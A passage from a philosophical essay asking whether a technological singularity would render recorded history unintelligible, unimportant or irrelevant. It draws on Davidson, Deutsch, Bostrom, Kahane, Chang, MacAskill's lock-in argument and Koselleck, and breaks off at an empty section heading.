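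Kuhn wrote in 1962 that scientists on the two sides of a revolution work in different worlds. Twenty years later, in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he described incommensurability as mostly local. It affects a small group of terms that depend on one another, while the rest of the language stays the same, so people can use it to compare the theories. On this account, the two sides of a singularity could lack a common vocabulary for some matters and still learn a good deal about each other.

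However, Kuhn's examples all involve people learning from people. His argument shows that we can understand a language we can't translate, but not that every mind can learn every language.

### Donald Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. To recognise noises as speech, we have to suppose that the speaker believes and wants certain things. We can identify only the simplest of these beliefs without also working out what the speaker's words mean. So any evidence that we could never interpret the noises would also be evidence that they weren't speech.

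Davidson had a second argument against partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a sailing boat with two masts, and says "Look at that handsome yawl". The friend may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, which is further back on a yawl, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that we and the friend agree about almost everything else, such as that there is a boat in front of us and that boats have masts. We can identify a disagreement only when we share many other beliefs, so we could never find enough disagreement to show that someone thinks in a wholly different way.

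Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. A series of AI systems, each built by the one before, could be a chain of this kind, with people able to understand only the first. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

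That is a good reason to doubt any particular case, but it doesn't rule the case out. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people whose mental age stays at nine can never understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, one of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lay beyond the concepts of a nine-year-old, and none of them could discover the mistake.

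In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), the philosopher David Roden applies Davidson's argument to technological successors. He concludes that it shows at most that someone could interpret them, not necessarily that we could. This seems right, because the successors could presumably interpret one another, which is enough to make their activity a language.

We might even have evidence of reasoning that we couldn't follow. A computer can check many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026, so a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true before understanding why. Davidson could answer that mathematicians understand what the theorem states, and that people designed the language in which the computer checks the proof. That is true of these proofs, so they are only partly beyond their readers. But if people followed less and less of each new proof and the proofs kept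 passing the check, it would be strange to conclude that the machines had stopped reasoning.

### Can people understand any explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of minds beyond our understanding for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to the way other systems suddenly became universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number. A basic calculator can do only a few tasks, but a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. There is no level above universality, so a faster computer can do the same computations sooner but cannot do a different kind.

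Deutsch thinks human thought has crossed a threshold of this kind. Successors might think faster and remember more, but people can make up for both with writing, computers and, eventually, improvements to their brains. If he is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity doesn't exist, and the comparison with the dog fails. A dog can't follow a human explanation because dogs never crossed the threshold, whereas people and their successors would both be past it.

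The theorem about computers is secure, but its extension to understanding is a conjecture. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program without knowing what they mean. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always work out the explanation from the steps. The success of science is some evidence that they can, since people who evolved to hunt and gather have come to understand quantum mechanics. But anything people can't understand would be missing from that record.

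An explanation could also be too long for a person to read. If it filled a billion pages, someone reading one page every two minutes without a break would need about 3,800 years to read it once, and would have forgotten nearly all of it by the end. Explanations are usually much shorter than the facts they explain, and a superhuman teacher might be very good at shortening them, but a short version may not always exist.

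The remaining remedy is to expand the reader's capacity to understand. Here Roden agrees with Deutsch more than his talk of disconnection would suggest. He regards human thinking as already including tools, and argues that connecting new technology to it could make inaccessible minds accessible. In his view, only the laws of nature would set permanent limits, so our successors might be cut off from us in practice but not in principle.

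But a person who needed a greatly enlarged mind to understand the successors might no longer count as someone from before the break. Vinge had this in mind when he said that the change would look like a moving horizon to someone who went through it. The answer then depends on how much people can change and still count as people from before the break. No one has a good argument that they would fail to understand their successors even with unlimited study and mental enlargement. But it is quite plausible that people with brains like ours and ordinary lifespans would never follow much of what their successors thought.

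Roden thinks it is in our interest to create posthumans or become them, because nobody can evaluate posthuman life without becoming posthuman or seeing it appear. He also says that caution would be justified only if we knew the worst case, and that we can't know it. But we do know of some very bad possible outcomes, such as the death of everyone alive, and we don't need to understand how posthumans think to want to avoid that.

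### Understanding in one direction

Later minds could understand us even if we couldn't understand them. Adults can follow the reasoning of nine-year-olds, and historians can describe earlier events in ways that nobody could have at the time, as when they call 1914 the start of the First World War. A successor would also have far more evidence about us than we have about most of our ancestors. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about fourteen centuries, although the people who tried had the same kind of brain as the people who carved them. They lacked a key until the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in Egyptian and Greek. Jean-François Champollion succeeded in 1822 partly because he also knew Coptic, the latest form of the Egyptian language. Successors that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing would already know our languages.

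Later minds might not understand everything about us, though. Roden warns against assuming that they would have all of our abilities and more. A technology that replaced language with some other form of thought might leave them unable to hold beliefs that can be put into sentences. Like the merging minds Vinge imagined, they might also lack the sense of being one person who persists through time, and so have trouble understanding a grudge or a will.

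Even so, understanding a thought doesn't require sharing the way of life around it. Historians can explain why a Roman general sacrificed to Jupiter before a battle without believing in Jupiter. Collingwood thought that only thoughts could be re-enacted and that the immediate flow of sensation and feeling was lost, so historians already do without part of people's inner lives. If Hanson is right that a computer could run a copy of a human brain, successors could also do something no historian has been able to do, which is ask the copy to rethink past thoughts for them.

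### Descendants or replacements

Hanson thinks of AI systems as our descendants. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Quillette, he argued that they grow out of human society and take on much of its culture. He also pointed out that ordinary descendants change. Our ancestors would probably have found many of our values disturbing, and our biological grandchildren's grandchildren may disturb us, with or without AI.

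Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, also see continuity. They describe their movement as heir to the Enlightenment's hope of improving humanity. Simon thinks they misdescribe their own aims. He cites Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which defines transhumanism both as an effort to improve the human condition and as the study of technologies for overcoming fundamental human limitations. Improving the human condition would make better human beings, but overcoming those limitations would make beings better than human, whom Simon regards as replacements.

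The two definitions differ less than Simon suggests. Glasses improve a human being, and a vaccine overcomes a limitation. A long series of such changes could produce someone very unlike us, even if no single change created a new kind of being. Simon would have a clearer case if engineers built a mind from scratch, rather than one that developed gradually from humans.

Roden's definition of descent covers both routes. He calls the whole system of people, their tools and their culture the Wide Human. A "wide descendant" is anything that part of this system, or another wide descendant, produces. This includes children, AI systems, uploaded minds and whatever those go on to make. Disconnection happens when some wide descendants split off and form a separate system. On this definition, successors can replace us and still be our descendants, because descent depends only on where they came from.

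Whose history it would be depends a good deal on what the successors inherit, as well as on their descent. If they kept human languages, laws and unfinished projects, our history could be the early part of theirs, with civilization as its subject. If they inherited little except the hardware, our history would be complete and a separate one would begin with their construction, in which people would appear mainly as the builders. AI systems trained on human writing begin closer to the first case, though later systems could discard much of what earlier ones learned.

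Historians could agree on every fact about Egypt and still disagree about whether its history is continuous, because the answer depends on what they choose as its subject. The last dated hieroglyphic inscription is from the year 394. Since then, Egyptians have changed their religion twice, and nearly all of them now speak Arabic. A history of their religion or language would have to say that its original subject was replaced long ago, but a history of the country and the families who live there could follow the same subject for five thousand years. Most Egyptians today regard the pharaohs as part of their own past.

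After a singularity, the successors would probably write most of the histories, so they would largely decide whether to count us as part of the same "we". They might understand us very well and still decide not to, as the protesters did with Rhodes.

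## Does a far larger future make the past unimportant?

Successors who counted us as part of their own history might still find us a very small part of it. It is easy to conclude that everything people have done so far would then hardly matter, and Kurzweil's sums about progress encourage the thought. Set out in steps, this argument from size is:

1. History after the singularity will contain vastly more people, thought or achievement than history before it.
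2. The importance of any part of history depends on its share of the total.
3. Therefore recorded history will turn out to be unimportant.

The first premise is a forecast, and the second is a claim about value. The second is weaker.

### One second in a day

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), asked how much would be lost if humanity died out early. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people live on it throughout, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ more human lives. According to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, an estimate by demographers at the Population Reference Bureau, about 117 billion people had ever lived by 2022. The past's share is therefore roughly

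117 billion / 10¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000117,

or one part in 85,000. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if all these lives together made up one day, everyone born so far would account for about the first second. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the same comparison using years of civilisation instead of lives, and got "only a fraction of a second".

The number of past lives is uncertain, because nearly half of the 117 billion were born before the year 1, when nobody was counting. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts its count at a later date and gets 93 billion by one method and 140 billion by another. Those totals would only change the answer to 0.8 or 1.2 seconds. The size of the future makes a much bigger difference. If most future minds run on computers and spread through the reachable universe, Bostrom's lower bound is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.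 The past's share is then about one in 10⁴¹, roughly the same as one molecule's share of the water in Lake Victoria.

Nobody knows whether these lives will exist. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated the expected number at no less than 100 trillion if people never leave Earth and about 10³⁰ overall. But an expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of an enormous future can account for most of it. If humanity died out in 2050, the people born by 2022 would make up about 97 percent of everyone who ever lived, whereas in an enormous future they would be a tiny fraction.

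Bostrom uses these figures to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over almost anything else. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when someone lives it. The future's total value is enormous only because every life in it counts in full. On the same assumption, a life in ancient Babylon also counts in full, so Bostrom's case for the future does not support the second premise.

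### What later lives leave unchanged

Adding future lives makes the past a smaller fraction of the total without reducing the number of past lives. If a doctor in 1850 set a child's broken leg and the child walked again, the child benefited just as much whether a billion people come afterwards or 10⁵².

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that if pain is bad because of what it feels like, a given pain is exactly as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one. The same goes for time. Kahane argues that humanity's eventual extinction can't reduce the value of what people have already done. It would be odd if a heavily populated future could reduce that value when extinction can't.

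The second premise also has consequences that few people would accept. Bostrom notes that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population. If an event's importance depended on its share of the total, the Holocaust would become slightly less important with each birth.

If the past is unimportant because it holds a tiny share of all lives, then every equally populous part of the future is unimportant too. A future of 10⁵² lives divides into about 10⁴¹ portions of 117 billion lives each, as many as in all of human history so far. A defender of this reasoning could consistently answer that the whole matters even though no single portion does, but the past would then be no less important than any equally populous period after the singularity.

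Some kinds of worth do depend on what else exists. Kahane's example is a broken antique statue, which is more valuable if few others like it survive. A sporting record also depends on what others achieve. The sprinter Jim Hines set a 100-metre world record of 9.95 seconds in 1968 and lost it to a faster runner in 1983, but he still ran that time and was the first to break ten seconds on an electronic clock. Successors could likewise replace humans as the best mathematicians on Earth, but people would still have proved their theorems, and proved them first.

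### Mattering in a million years

People often express this worry in terms of time rather than size. Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, discusses the common remark that "nothing we do now will matter in a million years". He replies that if this is true, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Anyone depressed by the remark is treating a fact about the distant future as important now, which the remark does not justify.

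This is a good answer to the idea that distance in time cancels importance, because the distance is the same in both directions. It is less effective against the argument from size, because someone could hold that a huge future makes a small past unimportant but not the other way around.

Nagel's second point does bear on size. He asks how it would help if our actions were going to matter in a million years. If relieving someone's illness is not worth doing for that person's sake, its distant consequences could make it worth doing only if they were worth something in themselves. But if relief from illness can be worth something in itself a million years from now, it can be today. Nagel instead traces the sense of absurdity to our ability to step back from what we take seriously and see it as open to doubt. Successors who could reflect on their lives would presumably have that ability too,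 however many of them there were.

### How much attention the past deserves

The second premise is partly defensible if we separate importance from worth, as Kahane does. He counts something as significant if it makes enough difference to deserve attention and concern, and how much it deserves depends on what else of value we are considering. A tragedy that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette*, a small English town's newspaper, may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England, even though the tragedy itself is just as bad.

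Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, defines a thing's importance within a domain as how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with the other things in the domain. His example is the playwright Ben Jonson, who would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even though Jonson's plays would have been no better.

This is the best reply on behalf of the argument from size. On this view, later lives take no value from earlier ones, but importance was always relative. Kahane's view of the universe seems to support it. He thinks no amount of empty space can make us insignificant, because it contains nothing else to care about. In his view, life on Earth is of immense cosmic significance if it is the only life there is, but our significance is "massively diluted" if the universe is full of other civilisations. A vast population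 of successors would be like those civilisations, but spread out in time. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, had agreed with Nagel that scale has little effect on significance or value, but wrote that Kahane's article gave him pause.

But this conclusion is much milder than the original one. On this view, things are always important within some domain, and a new, larger domain doesn't abolish the smaller ones. The tragedy is just as important in Didcot even if it matters less in the history of the county. Recorded history could therefore be a tiny part of the history of all minds and still be most of the history of human beings. The choice of domain also depends partly on whom one counts as "us". Kahane is writing about the significance of humanity throughout time, including people not yet born. If our successors belong to the same history as we do, they add to its significance,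 and only the early part of that history loses some of its share.

The importance of the past also depends on its effects. In an interview in The Irish Times, *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, the philosopher Nick Hughes distinguishes causal significance from significance of value, and thinks that any individual has almost no causal significance on the largest scale. Kahane's definition includes both a thing's value and its effects, so a small past that led to an enormous future might be very important in the history of all minds.

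Kahane does think that each of us is insignificant, because billions of other people exist. If so, a singularity would make recorded history insignificant only in the way that each of us already is. People still mourn individual deaths, although one person is a far smaller share of eight billion than one second is of a day.

He also denies that this is just a matter of limited attention. He argues that someone who witnesses a terrible tragedy shouldn't fret about a stain on their suit, even if they have attention to spare. That is right, but a stain is trivial anyway. When an accident kills a thousand people, no single death becomes trivial because of the other 999. Whether a large thing makes a small one unworthy of notice depends on what the small thing is, as well as on their relative size.

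A larger future would also contain more people who could give attention to the past. Suppose that N people ever live, and that each divides their attention equally among all N lives. Each life then receives N shares of 1/N, or one full lifetime of attention, however large N is. Nobody can attend to people who haven't been born yet, but if nearly everyone lives after us, this hardly affects our share. If people gave only a thousandth of an eighty-year life to this, everyone who has lived so far would still get about a month. Very few of those 117 billion people get that much attention now, since most left no trace of their names. After a singularity, the obstacle to remembering them would be a lack of records.

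Attention of this kind is different from help. *The Significance of the Past* (Kahane 2021) begins from the fact that we can help living people in need, whereas tears for the victims of ancient tragedies help no one. Future generations compete with the living for help, but a larger future can't reduce the claim of the long dead, who already have none.

### Why "minor" rules out "incomparable"

Anyone who calls the past minor has already compared it with the future, so they can't also call the two incomparable in the same respect. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* separates two terms that are easily confused here. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive relation, such as better, worse or equally good, holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommends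 the same usage. A new car and a donation to charity have no common unit, like the side and diagonal of a square, but the donation may well be morally better.

Chang adds that things can be compared only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. For example, chalk and cheese seem impossible to compare until someone asks which tastes better.

The argument from size depends on the past having only a small share of history's total worth. Calculating that share requires a common unit of worth, which is more than we need to compare the past with the future. Lives can serve as that unit only if worth adds up life by life, as Bostrom assumes for simplicity. Without that assumption, one part in 85,000 is only a share of population.

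Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays argues that a large gap between two things makes them easy to compare. She invents a very bad painter called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, although one wrote music and the other painted, so a difference in kind doesn't by itself prevent comparison. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. No one small improvement could make the comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

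We could replace Mozart with posthuman science in this argument. If posthuman science is far greater than the tally marks people once cut into bone, then the two are comparable. Posthuman science is then also comparable with every small improvement on tally marks, up to general relativity.

The last step resembles an old paradox: if taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain must be a heap. Perhaps comparability also fades somewhere along a series of small steps. But the comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi doesn't depend on the series, and the argument from size relies on the same kind of comparison, between something great and something slight.

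Even if everything in the series is comparable, the result may change from one comparison to the next. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this being on a par. In the 1997 essay she considers a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer, neither of which seems better than the other. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary improves that career slightly, but doesn't seem to make it better than the lawyer's. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the ten dollars would have made it better. Other philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, think cases like this show that the careers are incomparable. On either view, neither career is minor compared with the other. Posthuman music might similarly be far better than a beginner's exercises but only on a par with Bach.

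### If posthuman goods were of a different kind

Chang writes about values within our own way of life or conceptual scheme, and sets aside whether people can evaluate things across different ones. Posthuman goods might lie outside ours. For example, Vinge's merging minds might enjoy some good that only minds able to merge can have.

Human lives may not be the kind of thing that could have such a good, a situation Chang calls noncomparability. The number four, for example, is neither tasty nor bland, because numbers can't be tasted. If the posthuman good were like that, human history would have no score on it, rather than a low one, so the good couldn't make our history minor.

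The other possibility is that posthuman goods are of a higher kind. Chang observes that people who refuse to compare a friendship with a sum of money generally think the friendship is worth far more. She calls this being "emphatically" better, so they are making a comparison after all. Kahane considers the beauty of canyons on lifeless planets. Even if canyons have value when nobody sees them, and there may be trillions of them, he thinks it absurd that their combined beauty could outweigh all the suffering on Earth. He suggests, similarly, that one way to avoid this result is to rank the value of conscious beings so high that no number of canyons could match it.

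Our successors might have goods as far above ours as ours are above those of the canyons. A single posthuman life could then outweigh all of human history, even if the future were small. This would be a much stronger reason to call the past minor than any number of future lives. But nobody has described such a good, and if we couldn't understand what made it better, we would have little reason to believe in it. Even if it existed, lesser goods would still have worth. Kahane points out that if God exists, human beings have negligible value compared with him, yet religious believers have seldom concluded that it doesn't matter what happens to people.

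Strange goods also weaken the first premise. Newberry openly assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful unit over cosmological timescales, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² counts human brains copied onto computers. The largest published estimates are therefore of successors who are still much like us. The less our successors resemble us, the less we can learn from counting their lives about how much their history is worth compared with ours.

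## Can a later event end the relevance of earlier ones?

An event can take up a tiny share of history and still be relevant. In 1854 cholera killed more than 600 people around Broad Street in London. The doctor John Snow traced the deaths to one water pump and persuaded the parish to remove the handle. The outbreak was a cause of what came later, since some families died out and the others lived on in a different neighbourhood. It is evidence that cholera travels in water. Its lesson is to keep sewage away from drinking water. It is also part of a story, because historians often treat it as the beginning of modern epidemiology.

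Relevance as a cause is influence, while evidence and lessons together make up guidance. A singularity could end some of these without ending the others. For example, successors without bodies would have no use for Snow's lesson, but the outbreak would still be evidence about cholera.

### How a starting point loses its influence

Nothing can make it false that an event was a cause, but the difference it makes can fade. Imagine a country with two possible forms of government, A and B, and suppose that in each generation there is a 0.1 chance that it switches from one to the other. To measure the influence of the founders' choice, we can take the chance of finding A if they chose A and subtract the chance of finding A if they chose B. At the founding the difference is 1. A generation later it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and every further generation multiplies it by 0.8 again. After n generations,

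influence = 0.8ⁿ.

This is about a third after five generations and a tenth after ten. After twenty it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. By then the founders' choice hardly matters, even though there has been only ordinary political change and no break.

If the first switch is permanent, a country founded with A will eventually change to B and stay there, and a country founded with B will end up with A. The switch has a lasting influence, but the founders' choice still determines the final outcome, though not in the way they wanted.

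But permanence alone does not make early choices matter. If countries can change from A to B but never back, they all end up with B whatever their founders chose.

| Rule | Chance of A after 20 generations if founded with A | Chance of A after 20 generations if founded with B | Founders' influence in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in both directions, any number of times | 50.6% | 49.4% | none |
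| The first switch is permanent | 12% | 88% | complete |
| Switches only from A to B | 12% | 0% | none |

An early choice keeps its influence only if history could settle into more than one lasting state. People who think a singularity would make the past causally irrelevant therefore need to show that only one such state is possible.

Competition could make earlier events irrelevant. If companies, states or machines compete hard enough, only those that do whatever wins will survive, and what wins doesn't depend on who started the contest or why. Technological limits could have the same effect. There is presumably a best possible solar cell and a best possible computer, and a civilisation that keeps looking will eventually find them, whichever designs it tried first. If either argument held for everything that matters, it would make no lasting difference who built the first superintelligence.

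Both arguments work for some features of the world and not for others. About a third of the world's people live in countries that drive on the left. Neither side of the road is better, so competition doesn't favour either, and the side a country uses still depends on old customs and colonial borders. Similarly, two civilisations with identical computers could use them for very different purposes. Competition might also end because one competitor wins.

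### Lock-in

A more general version of this argument is that the effects of anything we do will "wash out" over a long enough time. The philosopher William MacAskill answers it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument relies on the fact that almost everything in history has kept changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, and then stays in one slot.

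The usual name for this is lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time once reached, so the events that caused it continue to matter. MacAskill takes a more exact definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to exist yet. When the ball has slowed so much that it can reach only two or three slots, most of the uncertainty has gone, although the ball is still moving.

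Some outcomes have been locked in already. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 there were none left in Europe. But rulers have been much better at ending things than at preserving what they wanted. They die, they can't choose the values of the next generation, and the officials who inherit their institutions interpret the rules in new ways.

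Advanced AI might remove these obstacles. Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last:

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts that AI in charge of the police and the army, or builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
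4. It regularly loads the original copy to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step with a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they had meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely or copy themselves. If people could design the next generation's preferences, a regime wouldn't need to spy on its citizens, because they would approve of it. And once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, no new invention would unseat the people in power. A technological limit could erase the effects of civilisations' different starting points, but it could therefore also preserve whatever differences remained between them.

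The power wouldn't need all of this at the start. Suppose a world government can very probably stay in office for ten years, and uses that time to make a further twenty years very likely, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 95 percent chance of surviving each term, its chance of surviving twenty terms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Twenty terms that double in length add up to more than ten million years, while twenty terms of ten years each add up to only two centuries. This depends on whether the risk in each term can stay the same while the terms get longer, since a longer term gives more time for something to go wrong. MacAskill argues that better technology would keep reducing the risk.

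Nobody has seen this happen, so the case for lock-in rests on an argument about engineering. It assumes that people will learn to give an AI exactly the goal they intend and to check reliably that the AI has kept it, which they can't do yet. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, but they didn't test the argument.

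If lock-in is possible, though, a singularity could preserve the past's influence instead of ending it. MacAskill's example is the American constitution, whose liberal values have lasted recognisably for about 250 years. If the United States were first to build superintelligence and then based AI-enforced institutions on those values, the few dozen men who drafted the constitution in 1787 would have shaped the very distant future in roughly the direction they wanted.

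### The hinge of history

A break that locks something in would make the events just before it more important. Suppose that in the twentieth generation of the country that switches back and forth, a new technology freezes whatever government it has. Without the freeze, the nineteenth generation's government would have an influence of about one part in 70 million on the hundredth generation's. With the freeze, its influence on the hundredth generation's government and every later one would be 0.8. The founders' influence would also stop falling and stay at about 1 percent. Vinge's advice about initial conditions makes sense for a singularity of this kind, and so does planning for one.

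Derek Parfit made a similar claim about the present, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that technology has changed the world faster in the last two centuries than ever before, and will soon let us transform ourselves and our successors. If humanity gets through the next few centuries, he thought, it could spread through the galaxy and be much safer.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) thinks we are probably not among the very most influential people out of the enormous number who will ever live, and he gives two arguments for this. He measures how influential people are by how much good they could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later.

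The first is about base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and we know nothing else, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of only about three. People who think they live at the hinge are therefore more likely to be mistaken than right, perhaps because their own time is the one they know best.

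His example of such a mistake is Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, who told the king of Qin that the chance to conquer the other states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because the king did unify China, in 221 BC, and although his dynasty fell about fifteen years later, the idea of a single Chinese state has lasted more than two thousand years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the base rate is wrong. MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim, whereas Parfit thought the present so important partly because there might not be one. If we are unsure how many people will live, we have to average over the possibilities, and a small chance of a short future then counts for a lot. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. The chance that you are among the million most influential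 people from now on is then at least

0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion ≈ 1 in 77,000.

That is still small, but it is about thirteen orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's figure. The difference is even greater for generations than for individuals. The chance that no later generation will have more influence than ours is at least 10 percent, because there may be no later generation.

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and had moral views that we now find terrible. If such a person had wanted to do as much good as possible, they would have done better to pass their money on to us. Since knowledge is still growing, we should expect later people to use resources better than we can.

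Mogensen finds this surprising, because earlier people can affect everything that later people do, but not the other way around. It happens because MacAskill's definition counts much of what people achieve through their successors as investment, and so leaves it out. The definition suits someone deciding whether to give money now or later, but it is a poor measure of which events shaped history. MacAskill in effect accepts this when he imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have decided humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it, and calls that moment "pivotal" but not influential. An event's relevance as a cause depends on whether it was pivotal, so the argument from growing knowledge does not apply to this kind of relevance, though the argument from base rates does.

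MacAskill also gives a good reason to think the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and if a few inventions decide the future, people are more likely to make them during that brief period than in the long periods before and after it. He accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years but sees no strong reason to pick this century, which seems fair. These arguments about timing don't count against the conditional claim that if a singularity locks anything in, whatever happens shortly before it will matter for a very long time.

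### What old events can still be evidence of

When a system's present state no longer depends on its starting point, it also stops being evidence about that starting point. If our imaginary country was equally likely to begin with A or B, and we find it with A after twenty generations, the probability that its founders chose A rises only from 50 to 50.6 percent. A single surviving copy of the founding document would settle the question. Our knowledge of the past therefore depends mainly on records, which later events can destroy, and fires and wars have destroyed a great many. But a singularity that began with machines trained on human writing would start with more copies of the record than any earlier upheaval did.

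A break could also limit what the surviving records are evidence for. Successors without bodies would learn nothing from Snow's findings about how to stay healthy. The findings would still be evidence of what happened in London in 1854, how cholera spreads, and how people reasoned about disease before it was generally accepted that germs cause it.

Later changes in understanding can even make old observations more informative. *What did Danto show?*, a 2026 paper on historical knowledge, describes Charles Darwin's 1831 trip to a Welsh valley with the geologist Adam Sedgwick. They spent hours searching the rocks for fossils and did not notice the scratches and stranded boulders left by a glacier. Once Darwin had learned to recognise such signs, he wrote that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than this valley did. Similarly, astronomers have found black holes in photographs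 taken before anyone had the concept. Successors who understood the world much better than we do might learn things from our parish registers and weather diaries that we can't, in which case a discontinuity in understanding would make the past more useful as evidence.

### When history stopped being the teacher of life

Lessons lose their relevance more easily, because someone has to be able to act on them. Cicero called history *magistra vitae*, the teacher of life, and educated Europeans repeated the phrase for some eighteen centuries. In *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004), Reinhart Koselleck describes how the phrase lost its authority.

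He begins with a story from Prussia in 1811. An official at the finance ministry wanted to print paper money to pay the state's debts. Friedrich von Raumer, a young secretary who later became a historian, asked whether he had forgotten what Thucydides wrote about the harm that too much paper money did in Athens. The official agreed that this was very important and gave way. Athens had no paper money. Raumer had made up the precedent, knowing that the official would rather give in than look uneducated. People could still win an argument by appealing to the old formula, but Raumer no longer took it seriously.

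According to *Historia Magistra Vitae*, the past can teach people to act more wisely only while the basic conditions of life stay the same. For most of history, these conditions changed so slowly that old examples remained useful. Frederick the Great claimed to have learned statecraft from the cases in his history books, and in old age he remarked that the same scenes keep returning with different names. He also complained that examples teach no one and every generation has to commit its own stupidities. Koselleck points out that this complaint was itself a lesson drawn from experience, so even the sceptics assumed that the future would be like the past.

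Koselleck (2004), in *Futures Past*, explains the change with two terms. The "space of experience" is the past as people now remember it or have learned it from others. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as they now picture it, including their hopes and fears. For a peasant in a traditional village the two nearly coincided, since the best guide to next year was what one's grandparents had known. From the later eighteenth century, educated Europeans came to believe in progress, and so to expect things that nobody had ever experienced. The French Revolution and new machines seemed to prove them right. In 1840 Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the past had "ceased to throw its light upon the future".

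That sounds like Vinge's opaque wall, a century and a half earlier. The loss of guidance was real but only partial. Tocqueville had gone to America to find out what democracy might do to France, so he was still using experience to judge the future, though he took it from another country rather than from antiquity. *Futures Past* has a chapter on the jurist Lorenz von Stein, who argued in 1852, from Prussia's economic and social structure, that a parliamentary constitution would not take root there. People had begun to look for conditions and trends instead of a Roman case that matched their own.

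Some things also kept repeating. *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, which opens a collection of Koselleck's later essays, describes his interest in "structures of repetition", which let people foresee part of the future because it repeats earlier experience. For example, people know roughly how the next election will work even though they don't know who will win. Unique events depend on many such repeated arrangements.

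The break around 1800 therefore ended the relevance of some of history's lessons but not others, and a singularity could end the relevance of more. People once trusted historical examples because they believed human nature was constant, and new kinds of minds, unlike factory workers, might not share that nature. Lessons about scarcity, bargaining or error might still hold, to the extent that they depend on the situation rather than on who is in it.

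### What later events add to earlier ones

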